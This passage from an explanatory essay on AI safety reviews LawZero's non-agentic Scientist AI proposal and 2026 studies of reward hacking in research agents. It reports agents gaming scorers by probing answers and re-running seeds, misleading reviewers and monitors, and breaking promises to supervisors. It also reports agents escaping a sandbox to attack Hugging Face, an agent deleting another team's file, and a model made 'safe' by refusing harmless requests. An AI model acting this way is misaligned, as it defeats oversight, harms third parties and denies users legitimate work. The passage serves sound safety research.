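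The 2025 proposal describes how such a system could suggest experiments. The system generates a possible experiment, picks a theory that fits the existing data, and simulates a result as though the theory were true. From many such simulations, one network learns to estimate how informative an experiment would be. A second network proposes experiments, offering the more informative ones more often, so researchers see a range of ideas and not only the one with the highest estimate. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical suggestions, and people choose which experiments to carry out.

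All the trial and error takes place inside the model, so the system never receives a reward for changing anything in a laboratory. It could still learn to suggest experiments that look informative only because its simulations are wrong. People would discover this by running the experiments, but the system wouldn't be corrected until the next round of training, whereas an agent in charge of a laboratory could adjust the same day.

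### Is the line between predictor and agent too sharp?

The proposal's critics doubt that agents and predictors differ as much as it implies. Bengio and colleagues contrast a goal-directed chess program with an ordinary classifier, but one critic points out that a classifier could rate chess moves by quality. If someone plays the top-rated move, the classifier becomes a chess player without any change inside it.

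A defender of the proposal answers that whether a system acquires goals depends on how its outputs came about. At one extreme, developers could train a system for years on a company's share price, rewarding whatever raised it, and would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. At the other, they could mark each answer separately against fixed data. The second system's answers don't depend on what anyone plans to do with them, whereas an agent that wanted a particular result would have to change its advice if its users changed how they responded.

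This account seems better, but it makes the difference a matter of degree. The chess classifier falls in the middle, because a move's "quality" depends on whether it leads to a win. The critic accepts that LawZero's measures push a system away from agency, but mainly doubts that they would still work on a system much more capable than people. For example, a powerful model of the world would probably include the model itself, so it might become aware of its own situation without anyone asking it to.

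Another objection is that training without consequences may be less efficient. If so, developers would need more computing power to make a system good enough to cure a disease, for example, and the extra power might bring back some agency. Nobody knows whether this increase would outweigh the reduction in agency from training without consequences.

### Can LawZero build it in time?

Other critics think the plan is impractical. Some, like Duraisamy, argue that a system can't learn what causes what from passive data. This argument is again weaker if the system reads about other people's experiments. The system can also learn from the order of events, since causes normally come before their effects, and from what people write about causes, which is often right.

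Cost is a more serious problem. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, to avoid inheriting human drives, so LawZero can't simply build on the work of the leading companies. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026), a tiny sum compared with what those companies spend. By the time a Scientist AI is ready, other systems may be far ahead. Even an equally intelligent one might lose to an agent that acts for itself. One critic compares it to an army that asks a superintelligent adviser where to aim while the enemy's weapon is already firing.

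Bengio's group hopes that learning explicit theories will reduce the amount of data a system needs. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo used those rules to generate games for practice. A Scientist AI would similarly learn compact theories about the world and use them to generate examples to practise on. However, Go's rules are known and exact, while a learned theory about cells or economies could contain errors, which would pass into every example the system generated from it. In 2025 the group noted that researchers had tried its preferred methods only on short theories in particular subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

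As a quicker step, the group proposed adapting an existing model into a guardrail. This would give weaker safety assurances, because the model would already have learned from human text and rewards. The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it supervised, or the agent might find ways around it.

### Agents built on the Predictor

The 2026 argument covers only goals that arise within the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or systems of interacting Predictors. It also assumes that people have correctly identified the harm to guard against. Bengio and colleagues call this very difficult, and say that a definition of harm that holds up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem.

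The most important omission is the safety of agents built on the Predictor, which LawZero says it is now researching. Turning the Predictor into an agent would be easy. The 2025 proposal warns that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have a program carry out each answer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says he wants to do something like this on purpose, using a scaffold that sends the Predictor different questions at each stage. He thinks the result could be a capable agent that stays as honest as the Predictor.

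Honest predictions aren't enough to make an agent safe. AIXI contains an ideal predictor, yet Hutter raised the possibility that AIXI would threaten its teacher. An agent built on LawZero's Predictor would have a goal that people could read, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of weights. But if the goal called for a long project, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would still help to achieve it, and a scaffold that queried the Predictor about this would get a truthful answer. Safety would then depend on the guardrail and on the people who specified which harms it checks for.

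### Testing the argument

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but it explains how people could try to prove it wrong. Researchers could train many Predictors, group them by overall error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would show that R_shell was not small, though a search that found none would prove little because it could have missed some. Researchers could also compare Predictors with similar errors to see whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the size of its adjustments, helps to identify the dangerous ones. If it did, C_bad might be large.

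Other tests would check whether a Predictor separates claims from facts. It should distinguish "a doctor said the drug works" from "the drug works", and its answer should stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question. These tests could begin before anyone builds the full system. One proposal is to train an existing language model further on rewritten data with LawZero's objective, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. The result would show whether the separation works at all on a large scale, though it wouldn't settle what happens in a Predictor trained from scratch.

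In one experiment, LawZero researchers found that ordinary language models can recognise certain kinds of random disturbance in their own internal activity. Developers use one of these, called dropout, during training, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could tell when it was being trained. A model with hidden goals could then behave well until training ended. The experiment didn't involve the Predictor, which is supposed to have no reason to behave differently during training.

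## Do research agents trained on results acquire goals nobody gave them?

LawZero's Predictor would never receive a reward for the effects of its answers. Companies train today's research agents in nearly the opposite way, using reinforcement learning to reward results, such as code that passes its tests. If this training gives the agents goals that no designer specified, reward hacking is one likely sign.

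An agent that cheats may have a lasting goal of scoring well. It may instead have a habit that training happened to reward on similar tasks, or it may be imitating what people do. If it has a lasting goal, it should look for another way to score well when somebody blocks the first, and it should behave differently when it learns that the scoring has changed. A habit should appear mainly on tasks like those in training, and imitation should depend on the examples the agent has seen.

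### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, a weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly, and the agents looked for training methods that would get the strong model past its teacher's mistakes. The score was

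performance gap recovered = (result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that reaches 75% then scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

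The agents also gamed the score. They could submit predictions to a remote scoring program as often as they liked, so they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of, which is the right choice of experiment by the measure of information gain. They tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding data, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary.

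None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work, because they adapted to looser limits by budgeting their submissions more carefully.

A fixed habit can't easily explain this flexibility, but the agents didn't need a lasting goal of their own to show it. The team had asked them to raise the score, and they pursued that assignment without enough regard for its purpose.

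A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, made cheating harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults in small models, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and had to submit their training code to a monitor. A separate program scored the trained model.

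For each of three to five tests, that program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed. It then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two tests and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 28%, but the geometric mean is

(0.40 × 0.40 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.20

or 20%. A method that fails to improve one of the tests scores zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting a single weak test.

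For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

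Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent copied the format of a test while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheat, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its fault, and none was the final choice.

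Re-running a method is an obvious way to raise a noisy score. Misleading a reviewer is more worrying because the agent is treating oversight as an obstacle, as we would expect if hard tasks require goal pursuit. Still, each attempt began in a fresh session with only a file of notes from earlier ones, and people had given the agents the score they were trying to raise. The monitor found cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, so it may have missed cheating they didn't write about.

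A search for high scores can also go wrong without any agent planning to cheat. In a longer run, twelve agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten safety measures at once. The top version scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed every check. But it had become safer largely by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so choosing by score alone would have produced a less useful model. Of the 73 versions that the checks rejected, 69 refused too much.

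### Who is the model trying to please?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models aim for high scores. An automatic process called a grader scores a model's outputs, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In ordinary training, a model that aims for reward looks the same as one that tries to do what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want.

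The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers about harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from documents in which the grader prefers single marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the team calculated

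gap = rate of single marks when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers double marks

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The team put the preferences in training documents because models often recognise a test when the prompt mentions a grader. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. The documents had to include both preferences, because a model that knew only the grader's might reasonably guess that everyone else shared it.

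The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either group against an invented European law, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

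Another experiment looked at honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
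| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. But the model became mostly honest after learning that the grader wanted honesty.

The best explanation for this is a fairly general tendency to work out what the grader wants and do it. A habit tied to particular tasks doesn't explain it well, because the model acted on preferences that the researchers had only just taught it. Imitation of human writing isn't enough either, because both versions of the model came from the same pretraining and the difference between them appeared during reinforcement learning.

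This tendency may not be a lasting goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might think about graders while programming but not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were much shorter than a research project.

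Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model in a way that taught it to rewrite the tests for its code. On one question of programming style, the retrained model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. A version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 with similar training rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so both models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

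Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from a model's internal representations. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in. When researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

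Attention to the grader is useful in almost any training task, which may be why reinforcement learning encourages it. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically how traits spread during such training. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

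As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a model has a useful habit for each kind of task, and at first it uses that habit 1,000 times as often as it tries to work out what the grader will reward. Both approaches succeed, and each round of training doubles the weight of every approach that succeeds in that round.

| Training | Growth of each habit | Growth of reasoning about the grader | Result |
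|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds on one kind of task | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | The habit is still 1,000 times stronger |
| 1 round on each of 20 kinds of task | 2 | 2²⁰ | Reasoning about the grader is about 500 times stronger than any one habit |

The amount of training is the same in both cases. Having a variety of tasks favors reasoning about the grader because every task strengthens that reasoning, while each habit is strengthened only by its own task.

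*Physics of RL* studies the same question with a toy model and finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Starting points also matter because a model rarely gets rewarded for something it rarely tries, so the behaviours it favours early tend to become more dominant. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect and uses it to argue for paying attention to a model's character before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

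The theory predicts that general strategies will do well, but reward-seeking is only one of them. Following the user's instructions and trying to understand the problem also work on many kinds of task. Reward-seeking earns more than these when the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If the grader always rewarded what people intended, training would not directly favor a reward-seeker over an honest assistant, but it couldn't eliminate the reward-seeker either.

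### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams, so they can also learn from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade code designed to fool the test.

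When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a cheating submission that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents with no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 cheated after receiving one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

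Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw one of them, 59 also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. After seeing a warning about an unlabeled cheat, agents cheated 20% of the time, compared with 82% when the cheat was labeled as accepted by the system.

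Vaid compares this to people, who are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it and get away with it. The models may have learned this tendency from human writing, but they may also have treated the accepted code as a useful example or as evidence of what the task really required. Some agents wrote that they copied the code because the system had accepted it.

These results don't fit well with the agents having a lasting goal. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%, so the tendency was mostly in the conversation and not in the model's weights. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with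 2% of the others. Yet on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

This is only partly reassuring for automated research. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent each other millions of messages, and a bad method could spread quickly through a team like that even if no agent had a lasting tendency to cheat. If developers later trained a model on the team's records, that model might acquire such a tendency, but Vaid didn't test this.

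### When agents look for another way round

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

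That change looks like pursuing a goal, since some agents found another way to the same result. But four models cheated more after getting stricter instructions, which is hard to explain as careful planning. The list of forbidden actions may have shown them ways to cheat.

Faisal (2026) reports a more serious case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They overcame several obstacles in pursuit of a score, much as Barnett and Gillen would expect. But the test rewarded breaking into computers, so the agents were also applying that skill to the wrong target.

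OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Why some models cheat so much less

Cheating is common, but its frequency varies widely. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In December the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The agents carried out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, with several attempts at each. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared computer deleted a large file that another team was still using.

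| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

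Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Ability doesn't fully explain the cheating either. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, while in one experiment a single accepted cheat led 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents to cheat. Opus was capable of writing a cheat, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain its honesty.

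These results are strong evidence that a capable research agent need not cheat. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal while keeping the ability that makes an agent useful. The public figures don't show which parts of training reduced the cheating. A very capable model may also cheat less partly because it can finish more tasks honestly.

A low rate also doesn't show that a model has no hidden goals. If varied training favours reward-seekers, and developers now penalise cheating, a skilled reward-seeker will learn not to cheat wherever it expects a penalty. The later version of o3 behaved honestly 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An honest agent and a reward-seeker that recognised Gray Swan's test could therefore both score close to zero.

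An agent that never cheats still has the goal its user gave it. GPT-6.2 Astra can spend hours planning, trying different approaches and working around obstacles while following the rules. The differences in cheating rates suggest that developers can separate capability from some unwanted goals or habits, but they don't show that a research agent can do the same work without a goal.
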